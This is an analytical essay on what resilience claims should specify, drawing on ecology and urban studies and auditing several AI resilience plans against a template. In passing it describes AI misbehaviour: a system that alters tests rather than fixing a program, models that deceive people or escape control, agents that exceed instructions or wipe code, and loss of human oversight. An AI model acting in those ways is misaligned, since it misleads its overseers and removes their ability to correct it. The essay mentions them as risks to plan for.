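# Resilience of What, to What, for Whom: Specifying Resilience Claims in AI Planning

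## Where the three questions come from

Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. C. S. Holling introduced the term in this sense in ecology in 1973, and it has since spread to disaster planning, city government and infrastructure protection. People who write plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also use it, in phrases such as "societal resilience" and "resilience to AI". Such phrases leave three questions open: resilience of what, to what, and for whom? Ecologists arrived at the first two when they tried to measure resilience in lakes and pastures. The third came from researchers who studied who made the decisions and who benefited from them.

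### Holling's definition

Before Holling, ecologists mostly studied how constant a population was and how it behaved near equilibrium. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) kept the word "stability" for what they studied, using it to mean how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance and how little it fluctuates. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between its parts. A system can be very stable but not very resilient, or the reverse.

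One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for long periods, then multiplies when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of balsam fir, and destroys much of the fir. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. The budworm population is very unstable, but its outbreaks help to keep the forest in its present form. The fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, then loses ground to them during an outbreak because the budworm harms them less. Afterward the fir grows back and feeds later generations of budworm. Holling concluded that this instability is what makes the forest community resilient.

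The commercial fish of the Great Lakes show the reverse. Before 1930, fleets fished sturgeon, herring and whitefish heavily for a long time, until the populations suddenly dropped. Fishing then eased, but no population showed signs of returning to its earlier level. Holling's explanation was that the lakes' water moderates extremes of climate, so populations there vary little and have high stability but low resilience. He also warned managers that pursuing a maximum steady yield may make a system more stable but less resilient.

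Holling called the range of conditions from which a system drifts back to the same state its domain of attraction. The system is roughly like a marble in a bowl with a slice cut out of the rim. The marble rolls back to the bottom after a small push but goes out through the gap after a large one. Stability concerns what happens near the bottom, while resilience depends on how far away the edge is. Holling proposed measuring resilience by the area of the domain and the height of the lowest point on the rim, but conceded that this would take an immense amount of knowledge about the system.

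Many later writers use "resilience" for something closer to what Holling called stability. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a short definition from the United States Geological Survey, distinguishes engineering resilience, which is about performing a specific task consistently and predictably, from ecological resilience, which is about withstanding disturbance without becoming a different type of system. The choice between them matters most when recovery is difficult, because a measure of recovery speed is of little use for a system that does not recover. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), some systems that have shifted into a new state will return only if managers intervene, and even then may not.

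The term "resilience" also shifted from describing systems to setting a goal for them. Holling used it to describe how ecosystems behave. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces its spread into public health preparedness and infrastructure protection, where it became a standard for critical systems to meet. A key step, on his account, was *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling with the idea. Once resilience is a goal, people need a way to tell whether a system has reached it.

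### A lake with two states

Practitioners kept asking how to measure resilience in the places they managed. In 2001, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues replied in *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* that the question has no answer until one specifies which state of the system and which disturbances are of interest. The paper works through two cases, lakes in the farmland of the North American Great Lakes region and sheep-grazing land in western New South Wales.

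A lake of this kind can be clear or turbid, depending largely on how much phosphorus is in the water. Phosphorus is a nutrient that reaches the lake from fertiliser, manure and sewage. When the water holds little phosphorus, oxygen stays plentiful through the summer, and iron compounds in the sediment bind the phosphorus that has settled there. When the water holds a lot, algae grow thickly, die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen near the lake bed. Without oxygen, the iron compounds break down and release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Both the clear and the turbid conditions therefore tend to maintain themselves.

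Carpenter and colleagues plotted the phosphorus in the water, which changes quickly, against the phosphorus in the sediment, which changes slowly. For middling amounts in the sediment their model has a stable clear state at low water phosphorus, a stable turbid state at high water phosphorus, and an unstable equilibrium in between, which is the tipping point. Write *c* for the water phosphorus in the clear state and *u* for its value at the tipping point. The resilience of the clear state is then the distance

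*u* − *c*

If a storm raises the concentration by less than this, the lake will clear again. A larger increase shifts it to the turbid state. The resilience of the clear state is infinite when the sediment holds very little phosphorus, because there is then no turbid state, and zero when the sediment holds so much that the clear state no longer exists.

Phosphorus in the surrounding farm soil changes more slowly still. As it builds up, the distance *u* − *c* shrinks and large pulses of runoff become more likely, though the water can look much the same. A gradually changing condition like this, which moves the point at which a system fails, is called a slow variable.

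Measuring *u* − *c* in a real lake is hard because fitting the model would take extraordinary data. But agencies often measure soil phosphorus, and resilience falls as it rises, so Carpenter and colleagues recommended it as a surrogate. A measurable surrogate like this is called an indicator. The following is a paraphrase of their side-by-side comparison of the two cases.

| | Lake district | Rangeland |
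|---|---|---|
| Resilience of what | The clear-water state | The state with both grass and shrubs |
| Resilience to what | A short-term rise in phosphorus input, from weather or human activity | A short-term change in climate, grazing or fire |
| Measure in the model | Distance from stable state to tipping point, in water phosphorus | The same distance, in grass root biomass |
| Slow variable to watch in the field | Soil phosphorus | Woody shrub cover |
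| Economic sign | Whether the market price of farming includes the cost of pollution | Whether leaseholders can earn money from clearing shrubs |

Everything below the first two rows depends on what they contain. Whether the rangeland counts as resilient, for example, depends on the first row. Shrubs had spread there at the expense of grass, and very few sheep farmers managed to reverse this, so the region was doing badly as a producer of wool. But some farmers switched from sheep to goats, which eat shrubs, at a time when goat meat was selling at good prices. Carpenter and colleagues therefore thought the region was likely to be resilient as a place for raising livestock, though not as a place for producing wool.

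Lake Mendota in Wisconsin shows the harm of watching the wrong variable. Its water quality collapsed after the Second World War, as farming intensified and towns grew. The authorities finished diverting sewage from the lake in 1971, but the water barely improved because phosphorus from fertiliser, dairy herds and urban growth had replaced the phosphorus from sewage. A project to reduce farm runoff achieved little because farmers had little reason to join. Managers next stocked the lake with predatory fish so that the small animals that graze on algae would flourish. This worked for a few years, until anglers took too many of the fish. Then the heavy summer rains of 1993 brought in the largest phosphorus input ever measured there. A more aggressive project began in 1998, which paid farmers to take part and aimed to halve the pollution that runs off the land. It was too new for Carpenter and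 colleagues to judge.

### Resistance, and resilience that nobody wants

The distance to the tipping point does not measure how hard it is to push the system that far. Carpenter and colleagues called this second property resistance, the outside force needed to displace a system by a given amount. Their examples of systems that last mainly because they are hard to move include certain clay soils and the paddy rice fields of Java.

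They illustrated the difference with two hypothetical systems. System A is more resilient, so it can move further from its usual state without changing into something else. System B is more resistant, so a given force moves it less. In their example, B outlasts A. To use invented numbers, suppose A can move 10 units before it tips and each unit of force moves it 2 units, while B can move only 6 units but each unit of force moves it half a unit. A tips at a force of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and B at 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12. (In the original, displacement follows a curve, so simple division would not work, but the logic is the same.) People who want to know whether a system will survive a storm usually want the force at which it tips, which depends on both resilience and resistance.

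Neither property makes a system worth keeping. Carpenter and colleagues distinguished resilience from sustainability because only sustainability includes a preference for certain states. Polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. So can turbid lakes: very few lakes that collapsed into that state have recovered, and some of those that did need constant intervention to stay clear. The manager of a turbid lake therefore has to break down the resilience of its current state. A plan to "increase resilience" that doesn't name the state it means could, taken literally, mean keeping the lake turbid.

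### How "for whom" came in

The 2001 paper's examples already suggested a third question, "for whom?" In the sheep country, landholders live with the economic results of their own grazing decisions, but in the lake district, farmers determine how much phosphorus is in the soil and the whole community puts up with the algae. "Resilience of what to what" doesn't cover this difference in who bears the consequences.

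In *Governance and the Capacity to Manage Resilience in Regional Social-Ecological Systems* (2006), Lebel, Anderies and colleagues asked who decides what should be made resilient to what, for whom, and for what purpose. They looked for answers in regional case studies by members of the Resilience Alliance, a research network. Anderies had also worked on the lake paper.

The Gulf of Maine fishery is the clearest of these cases. Managers set catch limits as if each species formed one evenly spread stock, but fishermen went where the fish were and used up one local population after another, even though the overall limits looked strict. As local stocks disappeared, large boats that could travel far drove out the small local ones. Cod-like groundfish collapsed, lobster became extremely abundant, and the fishing towns came to depend almost entirely on lobster. Lebel and colleagues described the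 result as highly resilient but, for many of those with a stake in it, relatively undesirable, which someone who asked only whether the fishery was resilient would have missed.

The people who take part in a decision can vary as much as the people who gain from it. Lebel and colleagues found that deliberations over land use in one Australian river catchment largely sidelined Aboriginal interests, while those over the Great Barrier Reef represented them much better. They also argued that trade-offs between social and environmental aims are political decisions and should not be left to experts and their models.

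They describe their broader findings, on which forms of government help a society manage resilience, as tentative. They assembled the cases after the fact, from studies that weren't designed for this purpose. Justifying the question "for whom?" takes much less evidence. One system that is resilient but bad for many of the people in it is enough to show that the question is substantive, and the Gulf of Maine is such a system.

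Urban researchers developed this point as city governments adopted the word. Fainstein (2014), in *Resilience and Justice*, objected that talk of resilience hides conflict and obscures who benefits from a policy. Cutter (2016), in *Resilience to What? Resilience for Whom?*, observed that the communities working on disasters define the term differently, and that the definition they choose affects what they measure and how decision-makers use it.

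In the same year Meerow and Newell (2016), in *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, expanded the three questions to five:

- For whom: who determines what is desirable, whose resilience has priority, and who counts as part of the city?
- What: which networks and sectors are to be resilient, to which disturbances, and is the aim to cope with specific threats or with threats in general?
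- When: sudden shocks or slow changes, the short term or the long, this generation or later ones?
- Where: where does the system end, and does protecting one area affect another?
- Why: what is the goal, and what motives lie behind it?

Their definition of urban resilience is wider than Holling's because it includes a rapid return to desired functions and the ability to transform systems that limit a city's capacity to adapt. The three questions do not depend on this definition.

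Meerow and Newell tested whether the answers matter in practice by using real map data to site hypothetical new green space in Los Angeles. In one scenario, a city department wants resilience to flooding and prioritises the neighbourhoods with the most land in flood hazard zones. In the other, a charity wants to strengthen communities by giving more people access to parks, and prioritises the neighbourhoods with the least park area per resident. Both could call their plan a resilience plan. Across the city's census tracts, the two sets of priorities had a significant negative correlation, meaning that places that rank high on one list tend to rank low on the other. Across the much larger council districts, the correlation was still negative but no longer significant, so scale matters as well. The exercise shows that a planner who leaves "for whom" blank still favours some neighbourhoods over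 others, though it doesn't establish which plan a city should choose.

Some critics would rather drop the word "resilience". Meerow and Newell report that the geographers MacKinnon and Derickson argue that a focus on resilience gets in the way of the deeper changes a society may need, and that "resourcefulness" would be a better aim for marginalised communities. Meerow and Newell think the concept can be saved if people argue openly about the five questions. This seems right, although open argument helps only those who can take part. Others have tried to build fairness into the definition itself. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) reports on a review of 171 articles from 2005 to 2015 that led to a definition of "equitable resilience", which takes account of social vulnerability and unequal access to power.

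### Three disturbances from AI

When the system under threat is a society and the threat comes from AI, "to what?" has at least three quite different answers.

Misuse is harm that people use AI to cause. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty somebody's bank account is misusing AI, even though the software may be working exactly as its makers designed it.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a system asked to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

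Displacement is the loss of work, income or role because AI takes over tasks. It can happen without crime or malfunction. For example, a translator can lose her clients to a lawful, reliable and cheap system.

### The form of a complete claim

The questions from ecology and urban studies fit into one sentence, which can serve as a template for any complete resilience claim:

> System **S** keeps function **F** above level **q** for group **G** when disturbance **D**, up to size **m**, strikes within period **T**.

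S is the protected system, and F is the function it must keep performing to count as having survived. The claim fails if the level of function drops below the threshold q. G is the group for whom the function is maintained, which may not be the group that pays for it. D is the kind of disturbance the claim covers, m is the largest size it covers, and T is the time span.

The following claim about Lake Mendota is invented. The lake (S) stays fit for swimming (F) on at least 80 days each summer (q) for the people who live around it (G) when storms wash in phosphorus (D), in amounts up to that of 1993 (m), at any time in the next ten years (T). The claim may well be false, but a sceptic would know what to look for, which they wouldn't if told only that "Lake Mendota is resilient".

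The value of q is a choice, unlike a lake's tipping point, which is a fact about the lake. Swimmers may find the water unacceptable well before the lake tips, so a claim with a strict q can fail while the lake is still, in Holling's sense, the same kind of system. The size m can also measure different things. If it is the rise in phosphorus concentration in the water, the claim is only about resilience. If it is millimetres of rain, the claim is also about resistance, because fields with good ground cover may lose less phosphorus in the same storm. Two experts could disagree about whether a lake is safe "up to size m" simply because one is measuring phosphorus in the water and the other is measuring rainfall.

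The template covers only specified resilience, which is resilience to disturbances that somebody has named. General resilience is the capacity to cope with disturbances that nobody has thought of, and no value of D expresses it. The template also has no letter for who decides, the question with which Lebel and colleagues began. Two councils could fill in the template for the same lake, one with swimmers as G and the other with farmers, and both claims could be true.

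## What published AI resilience plans specify and what they leave out

None of the six documents discussed below fills in the whole template, although all of them concern resilience to AI and some come much closer than others. They have different purposes, which affects how much a reader can fairly ask of them:

- Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, announced a grant programme in June 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the AI company OpenAI.
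- Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offered a framework for limiting the harm from AI systems that have already spread.
- Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that nations and firms that cope well with AI accidents can overtake rivals that develop advanced AI sooner. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the essay.
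- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that draws on over 100 experts, has a section on building societal resilience.
- Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the British Parliament in October what the government was doing about the risks of AI. He is the minister responsible.
- Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* presents a 2026 survey, run from Elon University, of 386 experts on how people will cope as AI spreads.

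### How to audit a plan

Start with the sentence in the plan that comes closest to a resilience claim. Copy what it states into the template and leave a gap wherever the text is silent, even if it seems obvious what the writer meant. Then check each entry:

- System: could it stop working? A hospital could, but "biology" could not.
- Disturbance: could an observer tell that it had happened, and how large it was?
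- Beneficiaries: is anybody outside the group? If not, the entry gives no help in setting priorities.
- Threshold and time: what would someone have to observe, and by when, to conclude that the claim had failed?

In cybersecurity, for example, Zaremba aims to work towards the safety of "our world's critical systems". He is fairly clear about the disturbance, which is attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He also gives some idea of who would benefit, since he expects to spend heavily on organisations that cannot afford the defences large companies buy. But he doesn't list the critical systems, and "safety" could mean that a system keeps running, keeps its data secret or recovers quickly. He also doesn't specify the size of attack to withstand, the level of service to maintain or a target date.

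A complete version, with invented details, might read as follows. A rural hospital (S) keeps patient records available to its staff (F), with no gap longer than four hours (q), for people who need emergency care (G), when ransomware (D) locks as many as half of its computers (m), at any time before the end of 2028 (T).

The same procedure gives these results for all six documents, in paraphrase.

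| Document | System and function | Disturbance | Beneficiaries | Threshold and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba | "Critical systems" for cybersecurity; none for biology | Engineered pathogens, cyberattacks, models that deceive people or escape control, effects on the young that need more research | Humanity, young people, organisations with few resources | Neither |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Elections, critical infrastructure, human oversight of important decisions | Fake media, cyberattacks by non-state groups, growing reliance on AI decision-makers | Voters in one example, otherwise society | Neither |
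| Jackson | The net benefit that a nation or firm gets from AI | Accidents, misuse, displacement and deliberate harm by AI systems, added together as a cost | The nation or firm as a whole | Implied: do better than rivals over the long run |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Societal systems", with particular ones in some examples | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks, fake media, manipulation, changes in the labour market | Societies, with workers in one example | Neither |
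| Narayan | Essential services and government computer systems | Deepfake fraud, fake nude images, cyberattacks, AI agents that exceed their instructions | The British public | Neither |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | People's ability to direct their own lives | The spread of AI into most activities and decisions | Humanity | No threshold; ten years or less is a forecast of when AI's role will grow |

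Four faults recur in published AI resilience plans. A plan may name a type of threat where it should name the system that is meant to be resilient. It may identify the beneficiaries only as "society" or some other word for everybody. It may combine disturbances that call for different responses into a single total. It may also set no threshold, so that no outcome could show the plan had failed.

### Threats in place of systems

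The OpenAI Foundation's programme has four areas: bio-resilience, cyber-resilience, AI model safety and AI's impact on young people. Biology and cybersecurity are domains that threats come from, safety is a property of models, and young people are a group of beneficiaries, so none of the four is a system that could survive or fail.

The mixture makes it hard to tell what the programme covers. A chatbot that manipulates a fifteen-year-old falls under both model safety and young people, while one that manipulates a pensioner falls only under model safety. A court that can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones doesn't clearly belong to any of the four areas. Zaremba says, however, that the Foundation will expand into other areas over time.

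In biology he has a good reason to leave the disturbance open, because AI might help people create many different pathogens. He therefore prioritises defences that work against any of them, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. But somebody still has to decide whose air to clean first, and a plan that starts with hospitals would differ from one that starts with schools.

Zaremba's historical examples are more specific than the programme. He compares AI with fire and electricity, which people made safer with hydrants, building codes, insulated wires and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker protects a particular circuit from current above a set level, so the system, the disturbance and the threshold are all specified.

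The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also sorts its examples by threat. Its main table has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, fake media and manipulation, and measures that apply to many risks. The columns are four things a measure can do: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. "Resist" here means making a shock less likely or less severe, which is broader than Carpenter's sense of resistance. Some entries do name a system. One is to divide a computer network into segments, so that operators can isolate infected parts while backup equipment keeps critical operations going.

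An example from New York in the same part of the report shows why the system and its function matter. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights continued to run late. The airports did well if their function is to have open runways, but not if it is to get passengers to their destinations on time. A planner who had prepared each airport separately for hurricanes could easily have missed the staff's dependence on roads and rail.

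### A process in place of a result

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI, which differs from Holling's sense of the term. Adaptation here means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They use "capability modification" for changing the capability itself or limiting who can get it.

They argue that capability modification will not be enough. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at at least $4.6 million, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build capable systems, and governments would have to police ever smaller developers. Small teams can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and restrictions hinder useful work as well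 as harmful work.

The framework divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The target company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise the messages, which is defence. Or it can plant misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful, which is remedy.

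To be resilient, a society must be able to keep repeating a cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the appropriate ones and measure how well they work.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the framework with three examples:

- In election manipulation, people use AI to make fake media, voters come to believe false things, and the result no longer reflects what voters want. Possible responses include criminal penalties, tools that trace where a picture or recording came from, and, in extreme cases, a new election.
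- In cyberterrorism, AI helps a small group to attack critical infrastructure, which goes offline, and people may die. Governments can get better at detecting intrusions, defenders can use AI to find and patch weaknesses, and hospitals can keep backup power.
- In loss of control to AI decision-makers, institutions rely on AI because it seems more efficient, until it is making important decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. Responses include limits on automation, compulsory human review, and removing harmful AI systems from critical roles.

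Each example contains much of what a resilience claim needs. In one, the system is an election, its function is to reflect what voters want, and the disturbance is fake media. The example doesn't specify how much fake media the election should withstand, or how much distortion of the result would count as failure. Loss of control is harder to specify because no attack marks its beginning. It can build up gradually without anyone intending harm. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples only as an aid to brainstorming, and say that a proper treatment would need "vastly more detail".

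The larger difficulty with the cycle is that a society could assess risks every year, fund sensible responses and still lose the ability to hold a fair election, because being able to adapt does not guarantee adapting successfully. The third step, measuring how well a response works, also requires first deciding what the response is supposed to keep going and at what level. So anyone who runs the cycle will need something like the template by the third step, and preferably at the first.

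The choice of definition also affects what counts as resilience work. Zaremba defines AI resilience as the "ecosystem approach" needed to mitigate AI's risks so that society can get the most benefit from it. Research on making models do what people intend fits easily under that definition. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, most such research is capability modification, which adaptation is supposed to complement, though their own paper blurs the boundary by including efforts to make AI systems act as people wish among the defences against loss of control. Two funders using different definitions could therefore pay for the same projects and report very different spending on resilience.

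### Everybody as the beneficiary

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the goal of improving the ability of "societal institutions to recover from disruptions". Hardly anyone could object to this goal, partly because the phrase doesn't specify which institutions take priority or whom they serve.

Narayan's statement has the same gap, although he describes particular victims, such as people who lose money to deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or pictures) and people humiliated or blackmailed with fake nude images. The further action he announces covers government cyber defences, major incidents involving AI agents, and essential services. These may well be the right priorities, and other policies may deal with the fake images. But "the British public" includes both people who depend on government computer systems and people whose classmates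 are blackmailing them, and this package probably does much more for the first group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a practical reason to be more precise. A community's location, languages and economic circumstances affect which measures suit it and how well they work. Lessons in spotting fake content, for example, are of little use to people who don't understand the language they are taught in. The same report notes that the benefits of resilience are spread widely, so any one organisation tends to spend too little on it. A measure's benefits may be too spread out for a company to pay for it and still miss the people who need it most.

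Jackson is the most open of these writers about whose interests he counts. He wants to protect the net benefit that a nation or firm gets from AI, which is the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He says he ignores how gains and losses are distributed, except between competing nations or firms. He notes that even in his most favourable scenario, some of a country's people may get the benefits while others bear the losses.

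Readers therefore know what the argument omits, but the omission still limits what they can conclude from it. Jackson recommends programmes for displaced workers as a source of national advantage as well as a social service, because unrest and violence would be expensive. By that reasoning, workers who lose their livelihoods quietly do less damage to national resilience than workers who protest. A country could do well by this measure and still be bad for many of its people, as the highly resilient Gulf of Maine fishery was for many who depended on it.

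The experts in the Elon survey worried most about the loss of human agency. Agency is a more definite thing to protect than "society". One of them, the AI researcher Maria Randazzo, proposed thinking of resilience as the preservation of dignity, autonomy and the capacity for reflection when algorithms govern much of life. Many of the experts called for an "institutions-first" approach. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that individuals cannot realistically detect bias and error in complex systems by themselves, so they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons to help them contest decisions.

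Rotenberg values institutions as a means to people's agency. A plan made without this purpose in mind might protect the wrong thing. For example, a court could decide its cases on time using AI-drafted judgments that litigants have no practical way to challenge. The court would have survived as an institution but would no longer support people's agency.

### Unlike disturbances in one total

Jackson uses "AI risk" to mean crimes that people commit with AI, job losses that lead to unrest, harm that AI systems cause intentionally, and mistakes, such as an AI agent wiping a company's code. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time or slack for correcting errors. Jackson describes four futures that range from significant net benefit to significant net harm. The benefits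 of AI are large in all four, and only the kind and scale of the risks differ.

Adding everything up makes sense for his purpose, which is to show that a latecomer could overtake a pioneer. In his illustration the latecomer's costs are 5 per cent lower. Suppose that both receive a benefit *b* each year, that the pioneer bears a cost *c*, and that the latecomer starts *k* years later with a cost of 0.95*c*. After *t* years the two have gained the same amount in total if

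(*b* − *c*) × *t* = (*b* − 0.95*c*) × (*t* − *k*)

which gives

*t* = *k* × (*b* − 0.95*c*) ÷ 0.05*c*

Jackson's graph has no units, so these numbers are invented. With a benefit of 100, a cost of 95 and a delay of three years, the latecomer catches up a little over six years after the pioneer started. With a cost of 50, it catches up after 63 years. A small advantage in handling accidents matters a great deal when costs nearly cancel the benefits, and very little when costs are modest. This agrees with Jackson's view that resilience becomes more important as the risks get worse. The result depends on his simplifying assumption that neither side's costs change over time.

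The total is much less useful for deciding what to do. The latecomer might get its 5 per cent from limits on how fast an AI agent can place orders, better policing of fraud or income support for displaced workers, and each of these mainly addresses a different disturbance.

Jackson's advice becomes much more specific when he turns to practical measures and separates the disturbances. He suggests that people who let an AI agent manage their money could keep a second account that the agent can't reach, so they could still pay their bills if it emptied or locked the first one. This suggestion specifies a system (a household's finances), a function (paying bills), a disturbance and a beneficiary. It lacks only the number of weeks the reserve should last. His advice that infrastructure operators keep some way of running without AI is nearly as definite, and he warns that maintaining a fallback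 costs money.

In a footnote, Zaremba counts the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda, but says the Foundation is developing that work as a separate programme because the economic transition is so large. The British government's plans also include an AI Economics Institute, which the employers' group CBI welcomed in WiredGov's *CBI responds to government's AI resilience and security plan*.

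Separate programmes are reasonable, since supporting people who lose their jobs and defending a computer network take different skills. But both programmes may miss cases in which one disturbance makes another worse. For example, a hospital might replace its records clerks with AI, then suffer a cyberattack and find that nobody there can run the paper system.

### Numbers without a threshold

The numbers in these plans are mostly sums of money. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and that it expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £100 million for a laboratory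 to detect and track biological threats.

Spending figures are useful for comparing effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a British grant scheme for safeguarding societal systems, worth up to £4 million, with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024, and concludes that known spending on resilience is small by comparison. But spending figures do not show effectiveness, and the same report found little concrete evidence on whether the measures it describes work against AI risks. Its examples come from older risks that did not involve AI.

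The British plans include one measurable indicator that is closer to what an auditor wants, the time taken to fix known weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan said in a speech that a central monitoring service had helped to cut this time from 50 days to eight, a large improvement. Whether eight days is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers can exploit a weakness, and the figure excludes weaknesses that nobody has found.

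Counting repairs has a similar limitation. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two government pilot schemes helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but a reader can't tell what share of the total that is. A plan could instead set a threshold that it might fail to meet, such as leaving no serious weakness in the tax system open for more than eight days. Even then, it would need a further argument that quick repairs help keep the tax system working.

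The plans also lack dates. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the October announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her complaint is mainly about weak commitments, but the missing timetable also leaves the template's time span unspecified.

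The Elon survey asked experts how resilient people would be to change brought by AI, but it set no threshold for counting as resilient. Within ten years, 82 per cent of the experts expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems. Once AI is much more advanced, 56 per cent expected it to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. In the face of that much change, 45 per cent thought people would be only "a little" resilient or not resilient at all.

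Many of the experts also predicted that people would passively accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient. One expert might call such people resilient because they carry on contentedly, while another might say they have failed because they no longer decide things for themselves. The 45 per cent figure is evidence that many experts are worried, but it can't be used to estimate how resilient people will be.

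### When an announcement need not be an assessment

One could object that this audit holds the documents to a standard they were never meant to meet. Zaremba was announcing a programme and said more about its strategies would follow. Jackson was trying to change how strategists think about AI competition. Neither was certifying that a particular bank or hospital would survive an attack.

This reply is right about documents that only propose an aim or a way of thinking, as long as nobody relies on them as evidence of protection. It applies best to Bernardi and colleagues, who say what their examples are for and what a fuller treatment would need. It also applies to the broad areas in Zaremba's essay, because a foundation may sensibly choose areas before projects. A foundation that required thresholds from the start might fund only what is easy to measure.

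The reply gets weaker once a plan begins to direct money. A grant protects some things for some people even if the funder has not decided which, as the two sets of priorities for parks in Los Angeles showed. Zaremba's essay does not need a threshold, but it is fair to ask what result would count as failure for each of the grants in the $130 million that the Foundation was finalising when he wrote it. Similarly, the British government can leave the details out of a short statement to Parliament, but the National Cyber Action Plan that ministers have promised should include them.

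The reply fails when someone uses a plan to justify accepting more risk, such as releasing a more capable model or leaving developers unregulated. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that "societal resilience" could become "an empty buzzword". It notes that technology companies have used the term to promote their philanthropy and argue against regulation, and that the term may shift responsibility to people who must then adjust to whatever arrives. It proposes adapting the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a set of indicators first tried out on a country, to measure what companies contribute. A company that cites society's resilience as a reason for releasing a model is making a claim about other people's safety, and those people are entitled to a full specification of that claim, including what is resilient, to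 what, and for whom.

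## Naming the system to protect

The first two entries in the template are the protected system and its function. Filling them in takes four decisions:

1. Choose the unit. It should be something that could stop working, at a scale that someone can observe, such as one country's card payment network rather than "finance".
2. Draw the boundary. List what lies inside the system, and separately list what it needs from outside.
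3. State the function. Say what the system does for people, in terms that an outsider could check.
4. Say what would end it. Describe the changes after which it would be a different system, even if something with the same name carried on.

The last decision is the hardest because working systems change all the time. A payment network can replace its computers, and a parliament its members, without ceasing to exist.

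### What has to stay the same

Cumming, Barnes and colleagues (2005), in *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience*, proposed that a system is resilient if it keeps its identity through change and disturbance. They were studying forest regions of Latin America that were getting new roads and bridges, where they knew too little to build a detailed model like the one for the lakes. Identity, in their account, has four aspects:

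- Components are the parts of the system, such as forest cover or the groups of people who use the forest.
- Relationships link the parts. Bees pollinate Brazil-nut trees, for example, and rules on land tenure settle who may cut what.
- Innovation is the system's source of new responses, such as a variety of species or of ways to earn a living.
- Continuity comes from whatever carries the system through time, such as seed banks, customs, laws and archives.

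They applied this to the sheep country that Carpenter and colleagues had described. One might define a ranching system by its ranchers, its livestock and the harvesting that links them. A switch from sheep to goats keeps all three, so it could count as an innovation, but the system would be gone if the ranchers left.

Many changes come by degrees, so the approach also needs thresholds. Cumming and colleagues suggested some for the part of the Amazon where Bolivia, Brazil and Peru meet, which faced the paving of a highway to the Pacific. They included the clearing of about a quarter of the forest and a halving of rubber or Brazil nut production from its 1990 level. For the reserves that governments had set up for people who gather forest products, the threshold was a net loss of 10 per cent of a reserve's population to migration within five years. The region would lose its identity completely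 only if it crossed many or all of their thresholds.

The approach also separates what a system is from what acts on it. Phosphorus can tip a lake into the turbid state, but Cumming and colleagues would probably not count it as part of the lake's identity. By the same reasoning, the share of an office's work that has been handed to AI is a pressure on the office. Whether the office is still the same institution depends on what its staff and the public can still do.

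Cumming and colleagues had not yet tested their framework rigorously, and they stressed that the choice of criteria is subjective. They thought that, ideally, the people who belong to a system would choose the criteria in workshops.

Judging a system by its output is simpler than judging it by its identity, but it can go wrong in both directions. Suppose an investment fund buys every farm in the sheep country, dismisses the farmers and manages the goats with drones. Meat production rises, so the system has done well by output, but the community of ranchers no longer exists. Or suppose a drought halves production for two years while the farmers keep their land and herds. The system has failed by output, although it is the same system and may well recover. Output is still the right test for someone who only wants cheap meat. Identity matters when people also care who does the work or on what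 terms.

### Two meanings of "AI resilience"

The phrase "AI resilience" leaves the unit open, because it can refer to the AI system or to the society around it.

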